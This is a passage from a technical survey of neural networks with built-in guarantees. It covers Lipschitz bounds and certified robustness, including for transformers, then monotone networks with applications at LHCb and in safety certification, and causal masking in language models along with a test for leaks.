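| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | – | – |
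| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0 | 41.2 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

The two-billion-weight LipNeXt scores highest in every column. At radius 36/255, however, its certified accuracy is only half a point higher than that of BRONet with extra images, which has less than a twentieth of the weights. At radius 1, it leads LiResNet, which is about forty times smaller, by eight points. Doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion weights added about one point to each score.

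Bounding how fast the output can change greatly reduces ordinary accuracy. The small XCiT transformer in Michaeli and Soudry's tests, which had no certificate, classified 82.0% of ImageNet photographs correctly. LipNeXt classifies 57.0% correctly when trained for the smaller radius and 41.0% when trained for the larger one. Randomized smoothing also certifies more images than LipNeXt. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% at radius 0.5 in 2019, while LipNeXt certifies 41.2% at the smaller radius of 36/255.

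CIFAR-10 has more results for individual layer designs. These networks trained without generated images.

| Model | Weights | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified at 36/255 (%) | Certified at 72/255 (%) | Certified at 108/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21 million | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| CPL | 236 million | 78.5 | 64.4 | 48.0 | 33.0 |
| SLL | 236 million | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
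| AOL | 136 million | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |

AOL has the lowest clean accuracy in this table and the highest certified accuracy at the largest radius, so the ranking of the designs depends on the column. The networks also differ in size and training, which makes the table weak evidence about the layers themselves.

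The larger LipNeXt does worse than the smaller one at the two larger radii, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small data set. With generated images added to the training data, a version with 512 million weights reached 92.7% clean accuracy and 55.8% certified accuracy at 108/255. But certified accuracy improves slowly with more data. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 measurement in which each doubling of the training set added about 5%.

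### Why attention has no finite bound

Transformers would be the natural way to make these networks larger, but standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved this in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020). In the simplest case each token is a single number, and the output at the first position is

$$f_1 = \frac{\sum_j e^{a x_1 x_j}\, x_j}{\sum_j e^{a x_1 x_j}},$$

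a weighted average of all the tokens, where $a$ comes from the trained weights. Take three tokens with values 0, $t$ and $-t$. At $x_1 = 0$ every token gets the same weight, and the derivative of $f_1$ with respect to $x_1$ is

$$\frac{2at^2 + 1}{3}.$$

With $a = 1$, the derivative is 67 for $t = 10$ and 6,667 for $t = 100$. A tiny change in the first token shifts the weights toward $t$ or $-t$, and the average moves faster when those two are farther apart. In general, the derivative includes $a$ times the variance of the tokens, which has no upper limit.

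Dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant because it multiplies tokens by one another to compute the scores. The softmax is not the cause, since its own constant is only 1/2, as *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves.

If the tokens stay within a fixed distance of zero, attention has a finite Lipschitz constant. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) considers this restriction harmless in practice, since a model has only finitely many possible inputs. But a finite constant can still be too large for a useful certificate, and the known bounds grow with both the size of the inputs and the length of the sequence, according to *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026). Layer normalization keeps tokens bounded by rescaling each one to a standard size, but Brau and colleagues point out that its own rate of change grows without limit as the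 spread of values within a token approaches zero.

### Transformers with enforced bounds

Kim and colleagues replaced the product of two tokens with a negative squared distance,

$$-\lVert x_i W_Q - x_j W_K \rVert^2,$$

up to a fixed scale. The result has a finite constant if the two weight matrices are equal, but can fail to have one if they differ. Their Euclidean bound grows with sequence length $N$ roughly as $\sqrt{N}\log N$, so going from 100 tokens to 10,000 raises it about twentyfold.

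LipsFormer, a vision transformer from 2023, replaces every component that makes it hard to bound how fast the output can change. According to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), the replacements include attention based on the angle between tokens, a normalization that centers each token without dividing by its spread, and residual connections that scale down each block's output before adding it to the input. But LipsFormer doesn't limit the weight matrices during training, so the bound can't be set in advance.

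Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, build attention in the same way as the CPL layer. For a token $x$ and context tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, their layer computes

$$x - \eta \sum_j p_j\, A y_j, \qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}(x \cdot Ay_1, \dots, x \cdot Ay_n).$$

The layer's derivative with respect to $x$ is the identity minus $\eta$ times the $p$-weighted covariance of the vectors $Ay_j$. The same covariance prevents a bound on the derivative of ordinary attention, but this layer subtracts it. The eigenvalues of the covariance lie between 0 and $\max_j \lVert Ay_j \rVert^2$, so the layer is 1-Lipschitz in $x$ if $\eta \le 2 / \max_j \lVert Ay_j \rVert^2$.

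This again requires bounded tokens, and each layer needs its own limit on $\eta$. The constant is 1 only while the context stays fixed. If the context also changes, the bound is still finite but can be larger. Furuya and colleagues prove that their transformers can approximate every function that satisfies both limits and outputs a single number. Their result doesn't show how well such networks train.

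Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, trained language models with a limit on every weight matrix, which the program restores after each training step. They removed layer normalization, divided attention scores by $d$ instead of $\sqrt{d}$, and replaced the usual residual sum with

$$\frac{N-1}{N}\,x + \frac{1}{N}\,h(x),$$

where $N$ is the number of layers. This average is 1-Lipschitz whenever $h$ is. They measure a change by its largest root-mean-square size over all tokens, so their constants are not directly comparable with those of the image classifiers.

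On the works of Shakespeare, a small model with a constant below 2 predicted the next character correctly 60% of the time. Its loss was lower than that of a standard baseline (1.29 against 1.47), although they caution that nobody may have tuned the baseline carefully. On ordinary internet text, with models of 145 million weights, the bound was much more costly:

| Model | Upper bound on the constant | Next-token accuracy (%) |
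|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained baseline | None | 39.4 |
| Weight norms at most 1 | 10 | 21.2 |
| Weight norms at most 8 | $10^{110}$ | 36.5 |
| Weight norms at most 16 | $10^{264}$ | 39.5 |

The last model also trained on four times as much text as the baseline. A bound of $10^{264}$ is useless for certification because it would make the certified radius practically zero for any realistic margin. The true constant may be far lower. In a test on 393,000 tokens, the largest internal value in that model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline, so the model seems to operate far from the worst case the bound allows.

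With limits on their weights, the models did train stably without layer normalization, while training failed for the same design without those limits. Brau and colleagues also consider training stability the main use of Lipschitz bounds in transformers for now, and they know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

Text also needs a different measure of distance, because an attacker replaces, inserts or deletes characters instead of adding small numbers to them. Brau and colleagues describe a 2025 method that bounds how fast the output of each layer in a convolutional text classifier can change with respect to an edit distance. One run of the network then certifies how many edits can be made without changing the prediction.

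## Making the output rise whenever a chosen input rises

A larger house should not get a lower price estimate than an otherwise identical smaller one, and another bankruptcy should not lower a loan applicant's predicted risk. In such cases, the designer knows the direction of an effect but not its size. A monotone network guarantees the direction through its architecture and learns the size from data.

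### Full and partial monotonicity

A function is monotone in one of its inputs if raising that input, with all the others fixed, never lowers the output. The output may stay level. A fully monotone function has this property in every input, so that

$$x \le x' \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \le f(x'),$$

where $x \le x'$ means that no entry of $x$ is larger than the matching entry of $x'$. The definition puts no condition on pairs such as (1, 3) and (2, 1), in which one entry rises and the other falls.

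A partially monotonic network is monotonic in only a chosen set of inputs. Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, test their design on loan records with 28 inputs, five of which have a required direction. The predicted risk of default must not fall when bankruptcies or the debt-to-income ratio increase, and it must not rise with credit score, income or length of employment. The same theory covers inputs that must not raise the output, because the designer can flip their sign.

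Non-negative weights and non-decreasing activation functions make a network monotone in every input. Making it monotone in only some inputs (partial monotonicity) requires changing only the first layer's constraints. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) summarizes a recipe in which the designer marks each input 1, −1 or 0. First-layer weights are non-negative for inputs marked 1, non-positive for inputs marked −1, and unconstrained for inputs marked 0. All later weights are non-negative. If an input marked 1 rises while the others stay fixed, no first-layer sum can fall, and because the later layers are non-decreasing, the output cannot fall either.

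### Why ReLU makes the network convex

With ReLU, non-negative weights allow only convex functions, whose graphs never rise above the straight line between any two of their points. The sums in the first layer are linear, and therefore convex. ReLU takes the larger of each sum and zero, and the larger of two convex functions is convex. The next layer adds these functions with non-negative weights, which keeps them convex. The same argument applies to every later layer, so a deeper network is still limited to convex functions.

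Such a network cannot fit a curve that levels off, such as $\min(x, 1)$. This function has the values 0, 1 and 1 at $x = 0$, 1 and 2. Suppose a convex function $h$ stays within $e$ of it. Then

$$1 - e \;\le\; h(1) \;\le\; \frac{h(0) + h(2)}{2} \;\le\; \frac{1}{2} + e,$$

so $e$ is at least 1/4. For the square root on the interval from 0 to 1, Mikulincer and Reichman (2024), in *Size and depth of monotone neural networks*, give a minimum error of 1/8.

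An ordinary ReLU network can compute $\min(x,1)$ exactly, as $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. This uses two negative weights, each of which reverses the direction of change, so together they leave an output that never falls as $x$ rises.

Under partial monotonicity, the convexity restriction also applies to the free inputs, so the output cannot, for example, peak at a moderate temperature and fall off on both sides. Passing the free inputs through an ordinary network first removes this restriction. Nolte and colleagues do this with chest X-rays, feeding the outputs of an unconstrained image network into the monotone network as free inputs.

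S-shaped activations such as the sigmoid also avoid convexity, because they bend both ways. But Sartor and colleagues point out that a network built from them has a bounded output, so it cannot continue a trend beyond the training data. Sigmoids are also nearly flat at both ends, and a unit that starts in either flat region learns very slowly.

### Maxima and minima, tables, and integrals

Sill (1997), in *Monotonic Networks*, replaced the activations with maximum and minimum operations. The network computes many linear functions with non-negative weights, divides them into groups, takes the largest value in each group, and returns the smallest of these maxima:

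$$f(x) = \min_j \max_k \left(w_{jk} \cdot x + b_{jk}\right).$$

Maxima and minima preserve order, so $f$ is monotone, and taking the minimum allows the downward bends that ReLU cannot produce. For example, two groups with one linear function each, $x$ and the constant $1$, give $\min(x,1)$. Sill proved that these networks can approximate every continuous, differentiable monotone function and used them to predict corporate bond ratings. They are hard to train because a single linear function determines the output for any one input, so each example adjusts only that function. According to Tan, a smooth version from 2024 is easier to train.

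A lattice model stores trained values at the points of a grid and interpolates between them. With grid points at 0, 1 and 2, the table (0, 1, 1) reproduces $\min(x,1)$ on that range. For two inputs between 0 and 1, let the corner values be $a$ at (0, 0), $b$ at (1, 0), $c$ at (0, 1) and $d$ at (1, 1). The slope of the interpolated function in the first input is

$$(1 - x_2)(b - a) + x_2(d - c),$$

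which is non-negative whenever $b \ge a$ and $d \ge c$. Monotonicity thus reduces to inequalities between neighboring table entries, and the training procedure has to maintain them. According to Tan, lattice models have run in production ranking systems. A full table for 20 inputs needs at least $2^{20}$ entries, about a million, so designers combine many smaller tables.

A third approach constrains the slope and leaves the weights alone. Wehenkel and Louppe (2019), in *Unconstrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, define

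$$F(x) = \beta + \int_0^x f(t)\, dt,$$

where $f$ is a network whose output is always positive. Its last unit turns $z$ into $z + 1$ if $z$ is positive and into $e^z$ otherwise. The weights of $f$ can have any sign. Since $F$ always rises, it can approach a plateau but never reach one, and it has an inverse, which some probability models need.

This construction guarantees the direction of only one input's effect, though other inputs can enter $f$ freely. Computing a single output also takes many runs of $f$, because a finite sum approximates the integral. A very crude sum can break the guarantee. For example, sampling $f$ only at the midpoint gives $\beta + x f(x/2)$, which falls wherever $f$ drops quickly enough.

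### Alternating activations

Sartor and colleagues keep ReLU but alternate it with its point reflection,

$$-\mathrm{ReLU}(-z) = \min(z, 0).$$

ReLU, $\max(x, 0)$, and its reflection, $\min(x, 0)$, never decrease, but ReLU bends upward and the reflection bends downward. A single reflected unit can compute $\min(x, 1)$ as $1 + \min(x - 1, 0)$, without negative weights.

Four layers with non-negative weights, three hidden and one for the output, can fit any finite set of monotone data exactly. The proof starts by sorting the data points $x_1, \dots, x_n$ by their target values $y_1 \le \dots \le y_n$, breaking ties so that no point comes before one that lies below it. If $i < j$, then $x_j$ is larger than $x_i$ in at least one input, because otherwise $x_j$ would lie below $x_i$ and come earlier.

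1. For every pair $i < j$, a ReLU unit takes an input in which $x_j$ is larger and subtracts a threshold between the two values. It returns zero at $x_i$ and a positive number at $x_j$.
2. For each $i$, a reflected unit adds up the first-layer units for all pairs $(i, j)$, multiplies the total by a large weight and subtracts 1. It returns −1 at $x_i$, where all those units are zero, and 0 at every later point, where at least one of them is positive.
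3. For each $i$, a ReLU unit adds up the second-layer units of all points before $x_i$, multiplies the total by a large weight and adds 1. It returns 1 at $x_i$ and every later point, and 0 at every earlier point.
4. The output starts from $y_1$ and adds $y_i - y_{i-1}$ times the third-layer unit for each later $i$. These weights are non-negative because the targets are in order, and at $x_i$ the sum is exactly $y_i$.

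For example, if the targets are 2, 5 and 6, the output starts at 2, rises by 3 at the second point, and by 1 at the third.

Exact fitting implies universal approximation. If a monotone network matches a continuous monotone function at every point of a fine grid, it also stays close to the function between those points. Any other input lies in a grid cell, and monotonicity keeps both the network and the function between their shared values at the cell's lowest and highest corners. Those two values are close together when the grid is fine.

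Mikulincer and Reichman had already proved the four-layer result for threshold units, which return only 0 or 1. The best earlier construction needed one layer more than the number of inputs. A small data set adapted from their paper shows that two layers are not enough. The target is 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). With non-negative weights, a threshold unit that is on at (1, 1) must also be on at (2, 0) or (0, 2), because its weighted sum at (1, 1) is the average of its sums at those two points. The units that raise the output from 0 at (0, 0) to 1 at (1, 1) therefore also raise it above 0 at (2, 0) or (0, 2), where the target is 0. Mikulincer and Reichman leave open whether three layers are always enough.

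A reflected activation between two layers of non-negative weights has the same effect as an ordinary ReLU between two layers of non-positive weights. Four layers with non-positive weights and plain ReLU are therefore universal too, although the non-negative version is not. But these networks are hard to train, because many units start out returning zero for every example. For practical use, Sartor and colleagues propose the layer

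$$W^{+}\sigma(x) + W^{-}\sigma(-x) + b,$$

where $\sigma$ is ReLU, and $W^{+}$ and $W^{-}$ contain the positive and negative entries of an unconstrained matrix $W$. When $x$ rises, $\sigma(-x)$ cannot rise, and multiplying it by negative weights turns it around. The layer is therefore monotone for every $W$, and ordinary training methods work without changes. The universality proof requires an activation that levels off on at least one side. Whether monotone networks can use activations that never do, such as Leaky ReLU, is an open question.

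### Adding a slope to a Lipschitz network

A bound on how fast the output can change also leads to monotonicity. Suppose every slope of a network $g$ lies between $-k$ and $k$. Kitouni, Nolte and Williams (2021), in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks*, add $k$ times the sum of the inputs in the chosen set $S$:

$$f(x) = g(x) + k \sum_{i \in S} x_i, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i} + k \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{for } i \in S.$$

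The slope of $f$ lies between 0 and $2k$ in each chosen input and between $-k$ and $k$ in each free input. The construction therefore guarantees monotonicity in the chosen inputs and limits sensitivity in all of them, but the designer has to choose $k$ large enough to fit the steepest part of the target.

The bound on $g$ must apply to each slope separately, so the distance between inputs must be the sum of the absolute changes. A Euclidean bound of $k$ would limit the length of the vector of slopes, which would prevent $f$ from being flat in two monotone inputs at once. For $f$ to be flat in both, $g$ must have slopes $(-k, -k)$, and this vector has length $\sqrt{2}\,k$, which exceeds the bound.

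One way to enforce the right bound is to keep every first-layer weight between $-k$ and $k$ and to limit the sum of the absolute weights entering each later unit to 1. Each first-layer sum then changes by at most $k$ times the total change in the inputs, and no later unit can change by more than the largest change among the units before it. The activation is GroupSort instead of ReLU because $g$ must fall at the full rate $k$ wherever $f$ is flat. Nolte and colleagues cite a proof that GroupSort networks with this normalization are universal. They preferred a different normalization that trained better, but they had no universality proof for it.

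Kitouni and colleagues warn about inputs that always move in opposite directions, such as $x_2 = -x_1$. If the designer requires the output to rise with both, the two added terms cancel on all the data. The guarantee still holds, but it applies when one input changes and the other stays fixed, which never happens in the data.

Sartor and colleagues compared several monotone designs on public data sets. The table gives accuracy in percent for three of them. For fuel economy it gives the mean squared error, so lower is better. Dashes mark results they did not report.

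| Method | Reoffending within two years | Loan default | Heart disease | Fuel economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 68.5 | 63.7 | – | – |
| Non-negative weights, sigmoid | 69.3 | 65.2 | 89 | 10.31 |
| Min-max network | 67.8 | 64.9 | 75 | 10.14 |
| Deep lattice network | 67.9 | 65.1 | 86 | 13.34 |
| Lipschitz monotone network | 69.3 | 65.4 | 90 | 7.58 |
| Sartor and colleagues' layer | 69.5 | 65.4 | 94 | 7.34 |

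The old sigmoid design comes within 0.2 points of the best result on reoffending and loan default. The gaps are wider on heart disease and fuel economy, but the fuel data cover only 398 cars, and several methods' errors on that data vary by one or two units.

These networks can be tiny. The Lipschitz network that Nolte and colleagues used to predict reoffending has 37 weights. The best competitor in their comparison has 23,112 weights and is slightly less accurate, at 68.8%. The competitor's designers trained it with a penalty, checked it with a verifier, and repeated the process with a heavier penalty until it passed.

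Tan argues that many studies of monotone networks use the wrong baseline by comparing them with unconstrained networks. Lenders increasingly use boosted decision trees with a required direction for each feature, which already guarantee monotonicity. In Tan's tests on synthetic data, monotone networks and monotone trees often did equally well. But when exposures went beyond the range of the training data, the trees' scores tended to level off, while a strictly increasing network kept ranking the riskier cases higher.

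### The price in network size

Universality theorems leave open how large the network must be. For $d$ inputs between 0 and 1, a target with Lipschitz constant $L$ and an allowed error of $\varepsilon$, the four-layer construction of Mikulincer and Reichman uses

$$(d+2)\left(\frac{L\sqrt{d}}{\varepsilon}\right)^{d}$$

units. With $L = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is 800 units for two inputs and about $10^{16}$ for ten. Ordinary networks also need enormous size for the hardest functions, so these numbers alone do not show that monotonicity is expensive.

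Mikulincer and Reichman prove that, for some monotone function of $d$ inputs, an ordinary threshold network can reach any fixed accuracy with a number of units polynomial in $d$. To approximate the same function with error below 1/2, a threshold network with non-negative weights, which make it monotone, needs at least $e^{d^{\alpha}}$ units for some $\alpha > 0$.

The function comes from the theory of logic circuits. Éva Tardos described a property of graphs that is monotone, meaning that adding an edge never turns it from true to false. Small circuits can compute this property if they contain NOT gates, but circuits without NOT gates must be exponentially large to do so. Negative weights act like NOT gates in a neural network. They let it compute intermediate results that fall as an input rises and combine them into an output that doesn't fall.

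A monotone network may therefore fit poorly even when the target is monotone and the architecture is universal in theory. The theorem concerns one specially built function and leaves $\alpha$ unspecified, so it doesn't show when the gap matters in practice. A direct test is to train an ordinary network of the same size on the same data. If it fits much better and its outputs are nearly monotone anyway, the sign constraint is probably the problem, and a Lipschitz network is worth trying. The theorem doesn't apply to a Lipschitz network, because its inner network can have negative weights, but it may still need to be large for some functions like the one in the theorem.

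### Selecting particle collisions at LHCb

LHCb is an experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider in which protons collide about 30 million times a second. Software called the trigger decides in real time which collisions to keep and permanently discards the rest. It has to cut the data from 4 terabytes per second to 10 gigabytes per second, according to *Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system* (Delaney, Schulte and colleagues, 2023).

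Kitouni and colleagues developed their architecture for the first stage of this trigger. Their network looks for pairs of tracks from the decay of a particle that contains a beauty or charm quark. Such particles typically travel about a centimeter before they decay, and their decay products have high transverse momentum, which is momentum at right angles to the beam. The network has three layers of width 20 and four inputs, including the total transverse momentum of the two tracks and a measure of their displacement from the collision point.

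An unconstrained network learned to reject the most displaced pairs. This made statistical sense in the simulated training data, where few beauty or charm particles live long enough to produce such pairs and many of the pairs come from collisions with detector material. But physicists especially want to study the longest-lived particles, and some theories of dark matter predict unknown particles that live even longer. The training data cannot include all of these. Monotonicity ensures that greater displacement, with everything else equal, never lowers a pair's score. The bounded slopes limit how much a small input error can change the score, which matters because the simulation is imperfect and the detector's behavior drifts.

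In a simplified test with two inputs, the monotone network selected decays at a nearly uniform rate for lifetimes above a few trillionths of a second. It selected a few percent fewer decays overall than the unconstrained network. Boosted trees with a monotonicity constraint also fixed the lifetime problem, but their jagged decision boundary caused jumps in the selection rate, which complicate later measurements. The full network ran four times faster than the boosted trees it replaced.

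The second stage of the trigger uses larger networks of the same type to find beauty decays. One examines pairs of tracks and is monotone in four of its nine inputs, while the other examines groups of three and is monotone in seven of 17. Delaney and colleagues compared the two-track network with an unconstrained one of the same size. The monotone network selected more of the highly displaced decays and performed similarly elsewhere. Its selection rate still dropped slightly at the largest displacements, because flight distance is not among the constrained inputs, and other inputs can look more like background when flight distance is large.

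These networks are harder to compare with the boosted trees of earlier years. Schulte, Delaney and colleagues (2023) put the trees' overall selection rate at about 80% in *Development of the Topological Trigger for LHCb Run 3*. The new networks also reached about 80% for one simulated decay at high transverse momentum, even with half the planned output. But the collision intensity is now five times higher, so the two figures come from very different conditions.

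LHCb has since used networks with bounded slopes to identify muons and electrons too. *Real-time lepton identification at LHCb in Run 3 using Lipschitz neural networks* (Casais Vidal, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes networks that limit sensitivity to the inputs but leave out the term that enforces monotonicity. Each has about 500 weights and takes less than a tenth of a microsecond per collision. The networks now run in the live trigger, although the published measurements come from simulation.

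At the same rate of false identifications, the muon network finds up to 1.3 times as many muons as the earlier method. The electron network finds 1.04 to 1.5 times as many electrons at momenta above 6 GeV. Below 6 GeV, it finds 69% of them, compared with 12% for the earlier method, which relied on a single ratio of energy to momentum.

The bound on the slopes accounts for little of this gain, because otherwise identical networks with practically no bound did equally well under normal conditions. It helped only when Casais Vidal and colleagues severely distorted the simulated detector. When they shifted two muon stations 20 millimeters in opposite directions, far more than anyone expects in operation, the bounded network still found 83% of muons and the unbounded one 75%. When they made electron showers 30% wider than normal, the figures were 81% and 76%.

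### Certifying that a system stays safe

Monotone networks can also help prove facts about other systems. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) uses them to show that a system such as a road network never enters an unsafe state. The system moves from state $x$ to state $F(x)$ at each step, and the method needs only a simulator that computes $F$.

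The proof uses a barrier certificate, a function $B$ that is low on all starting states and high on all unsafe ones. If no step can take the system from a low value of $B$ to a high one, the system never becomes unsafe. Checking this for every state is normally the hard part, because the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

Alavi and colleagues assume that the system is monotone, so that a larger state now leads to a larger state at the next step. For example, having more cars on a road now never leads to fewer cars later. They also assume that every state larger than an unsafe one is unsafe. They prove that, under these assumptions, the system is safe if and only if a monotone barrier certificate exists.

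A monotone certificate needs checking only at the corners of boxes. Consider all states between a lowest corner $a$ and a highest corner $c$, and let $\delta$ be the limit for a low value. The program checks that if $B(a) \le \delta$, then $B(F(c)) \le \delta$. Now take any state $x$ in the box with $B(x) \le \delta$. Since $a \le x$, we have $B(a) \le \delta$, and the check gives $B(F(c)) \le \delta$. Since $x \le c$,

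$$B(F(x)) \le B(F(c)) \le \delta.$$

One simulator query at $c$ therefore covers infinitely many states. For systems with outside disturbances, the program uses the corners of the disturbance range in the same way.

The architecture guarantees that $B$ is monotone, but training has to satisfy the corner conditions. The loss adds up all violations of these conditions, so a loss of exactly zero proves that the simulated system is safe. If training doesn't reach zero, the program divides the boxes further or checks several steps at once. When it checked single steps on a traffic model with two state variables, it failed with four boxes and succeeded with 103,000.

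On a two-species population model, the method needed 9 simulator queries and 5.2 seconds, while the two competing methods needed 1,000 and 1 million queries. With three or more species, both competing methods either failed to converge within 12 hours or ran out of memory. The table shows some of the largest systems that Alavi and colleagues certified.

| System | State variables | Simulator queries | Time (seconds) |
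|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillators on a power-grid model | 13,659 | 13,666 | 787 |
| Freeway traffic | 1,000 | 151,001 | 542 |
| Interacting populations | 2,000 | 2,301 | 62 |
| Ribosomes moving along RNA | 1,000 | 16,001 | 14,113 |

The number of queries provably grows only in proportion to the number of state variables, provided that the number of boxes at the start doesn't grow with it. The method assumes that the system is monotone, usually from knowledge of its physics, and a finite number of simulator queries could not establish this.

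The choice of monotone architecture made a large difference. Alavi and colleagues designed a network that returns the minimum of several small monotone networks, each applied to the maximum of a set of linear functions with non-negative weights. They also tried a plain network with non-negative weights and a min-max network like Sill's, both of about the same size, on the population and traffic models, but neither yielded a certificate within 12 hours.

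## Keeping later tokens from influencing earlier outputs

A monotone network restricts how an output depends on an input. Language models need a stricter rule: some outputs must not depend on certain inputs at all. Most of these models generate text one token at a time, so when a model generates a token, the later ones do not exist yet. During training, however, the whole text is in memory, and the network must compute each output as if the later tokens were missing. The causal mask guarantees this by removing every path from later tokens to earlier outputs.

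### From attention to the causal mask

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each position in the text. The list starts as a code for the token at that position, and every layer updates it. Only attention moves information between positions. In the attention formula given earlier, row $i$ of the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ holds the query $q_i$, the key $k_i$ and the value $v_i$ of position $i$. The output at position $i$ is a weighted sum of the values, and the weights are the softmax of the scores $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}$ over all positions $j$.

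*Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, sets $s_{ij}$ to minus infinity whenever $j$ is later than $i$, and only then applies the softmax. Suppose a text has three tokens and the scores at the second position are (1, 2, 5). Without a mask, the weights are about (0.02, 0.05, 0.94), so the output at the second position comes mostly from the third token. The mask changes the scores to (1, 2, −∞). Since $e^{-\infty} = 0$, the weights become

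$$\left(\frac{e^1}{e^1+e^2},\; \frac{e^2}{e^1+e^2},\; 0\right) \approx (0.27,\; 0.73,\; 0).$$

The mask has to come before the softmax. If a program computed the unmasked weights and then set the third one to zero, the first two tokens would keep weights of 0.02 and 0.05. If the third score were 0 instead of 5, they would keep 0.24 and 0.67, so the third token would still influence the output through the shared denominator.

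### Why later tokens have no influence at any depth

The claim is that after any number of layers, the list at position $i$ depends only on tokens 1 to $i$. It holds before the first layer because the initial list depends only on token $i$ and possibly its position number.

Now suppose the claim holds after some number of layers. In the next layer, attention at position $i$ uses the query at $i$ and the keys and values at positions $j \le i$. Since $j \le i$, the assumption implies that all of these depend only on tokens 1 to $i$. The other steps (the feed-forward network, normalization and residual connections) use only the list at position $i$. The claim therefore holds after this layer and, by induction, at every depth.

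The proof holds for any weights, so this is a guarantee by construction. But it assumes that only attention mixes positions, which is not true of many newer designs.

### What the mask makes possible

With the mask, a network can train on every position in a single pass. *Beyond Language* (2024) illustrates this with the sentence "a teacher and you are a student". The input is a start marker followed by the sentence, and the target is the sentence followed by an end marker. The network should predict "a" at the start marker, "teacher" at "a", and so on, for a total of eight predictions. Without the mask, the network could read each answer from the next position, and training would teach it to copy.

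The mask also speeds up generation. Adding a token cannot change the keys and values at earlier positions, so the program can store them and compute only those of the new token. *DualDiffusion* (2026) explains that the work per step then grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square. For a text of 1,000 tokens, a layer with stored keys computes 1,000 scores per step instead of the million needed to recompute full attention.

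Finally, the mask gives a whole text a properly normalized probability. *Hierarchical Transformers Are More Efficient Language Models* (2021) defines an autoregressive model by the product

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

Summing over $x_n$ first shows that the probabilities of all texts of $n$ tokens sum to one. Only the last factor depends on $x_n$, and its values sum to one because they come from a softmax. This leaves the same product with $n-1$ factors, and repeating the step reduces the total to one. The argument would fail if earlier factors could depend on later tokens. For example, a network that saw each next token could give it probability 1. With a vocabulary of two tokens, all eight texts of length three would then have probability 1, for a total of 8.

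### Text-diffusion models without the mask

Masked diffusion models give up these advantages to write several tokens at once. ("Masked" refers to blanks in the text, not to the causal mask.) Generation starts from a row of blanks. At each step the network predicts all the missing tokens, and the program fills in some of them, in any order. Useful context can lie on either side of a blank, so models such as LLaDA and Dream let every position use information from every other position.

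LLaDA performs about as well as Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, according to *EntropyCache* (2026). But filling in a single blank changes the lists at all positions, so stored keys and values go out of date. Some programs reuse them anyway and refresh them from time to time. *KV Cache Quantization for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that the reused values are only approximations, whereas under a causal mask they are exact. The product formula also doesn't apply directly, because it requires every prediction to ignore later tokens.

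Block diffusion, which *Retrofitting Linear Attention into Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes as a common compromise, divides the text into blocks and lets each position use only its own block and all earlier ones. The same induction proof, applied to blocks instead of positions, shows that no output depends on a later block. The program can therefore store exact keys and values for finished blocks. *Bifocal Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that blocks of one token give the ordinary causal mask, while a single block covering the whole text removes the restriction. Larger blocks give positions more context from the right but allow less reuse of earlier computation.

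Block diffusion models usually train on a clean copy of the text alongside a copy with blanks. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) drops the clean copy, which halves the training compute and keeps the same attention pattern.

### Testing a model for causality

One can test whether a model meets this definition by running it on a text, changing a late token, running it again, and comparing everything the model computed at earlier positions. A correct model does identical arithmetic at those positions in both runs. In *The Mask Is Not the Model*, Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026) change the last token and compare every layer, so the first layer with a difference shows where the leak is. They found differences of exactly zero in eight public models.

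They then deliberately inserted leaks, using eight kinds of fault at three depths in each model. The test identified the faulty layer in all 192 cases. Inspecting the attention masks found none of the leaks, as expected, because the faults altered the layers' outputs and left the masks intact. On 96 of these cases, checking only the final outputs also detected every leak but couldn't locate it. Checking for nonzero gradients from later tokens located every leak too, but required more computation.

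The test also found an accidental leak in two released models, Zamba2 and Nemotron-H. Both include state-space layers, which carry a running summary of the text from left to right and so have no mask to inspect. For speed, the program splits the text into chunks and passes summaries between them. In the Transformers software library, the code that passes these summaries for the two models summed over the wrong axis, which let later chunks influence earlier ones. The error affects only the fallback code that runs when certain optional fast routines are missing. A two-line correction brought the difference in Nemotron-H to zero.

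Kim and colleagues originally tested with 48 tokens, which would have missed the error because the chunks are 256 tokens long in Zamba2 and 128 in Nemotron-H. A test text must be longer than any chunk or attention window in the model.

Three Falcon-H1 models passed the test with no output differences, but only because, as loaded on the test machine, they returned the same output for every input. Kim and colleagues therefore accept a pass only if the test also detects a leak they deliberately insert into the same loaded model.

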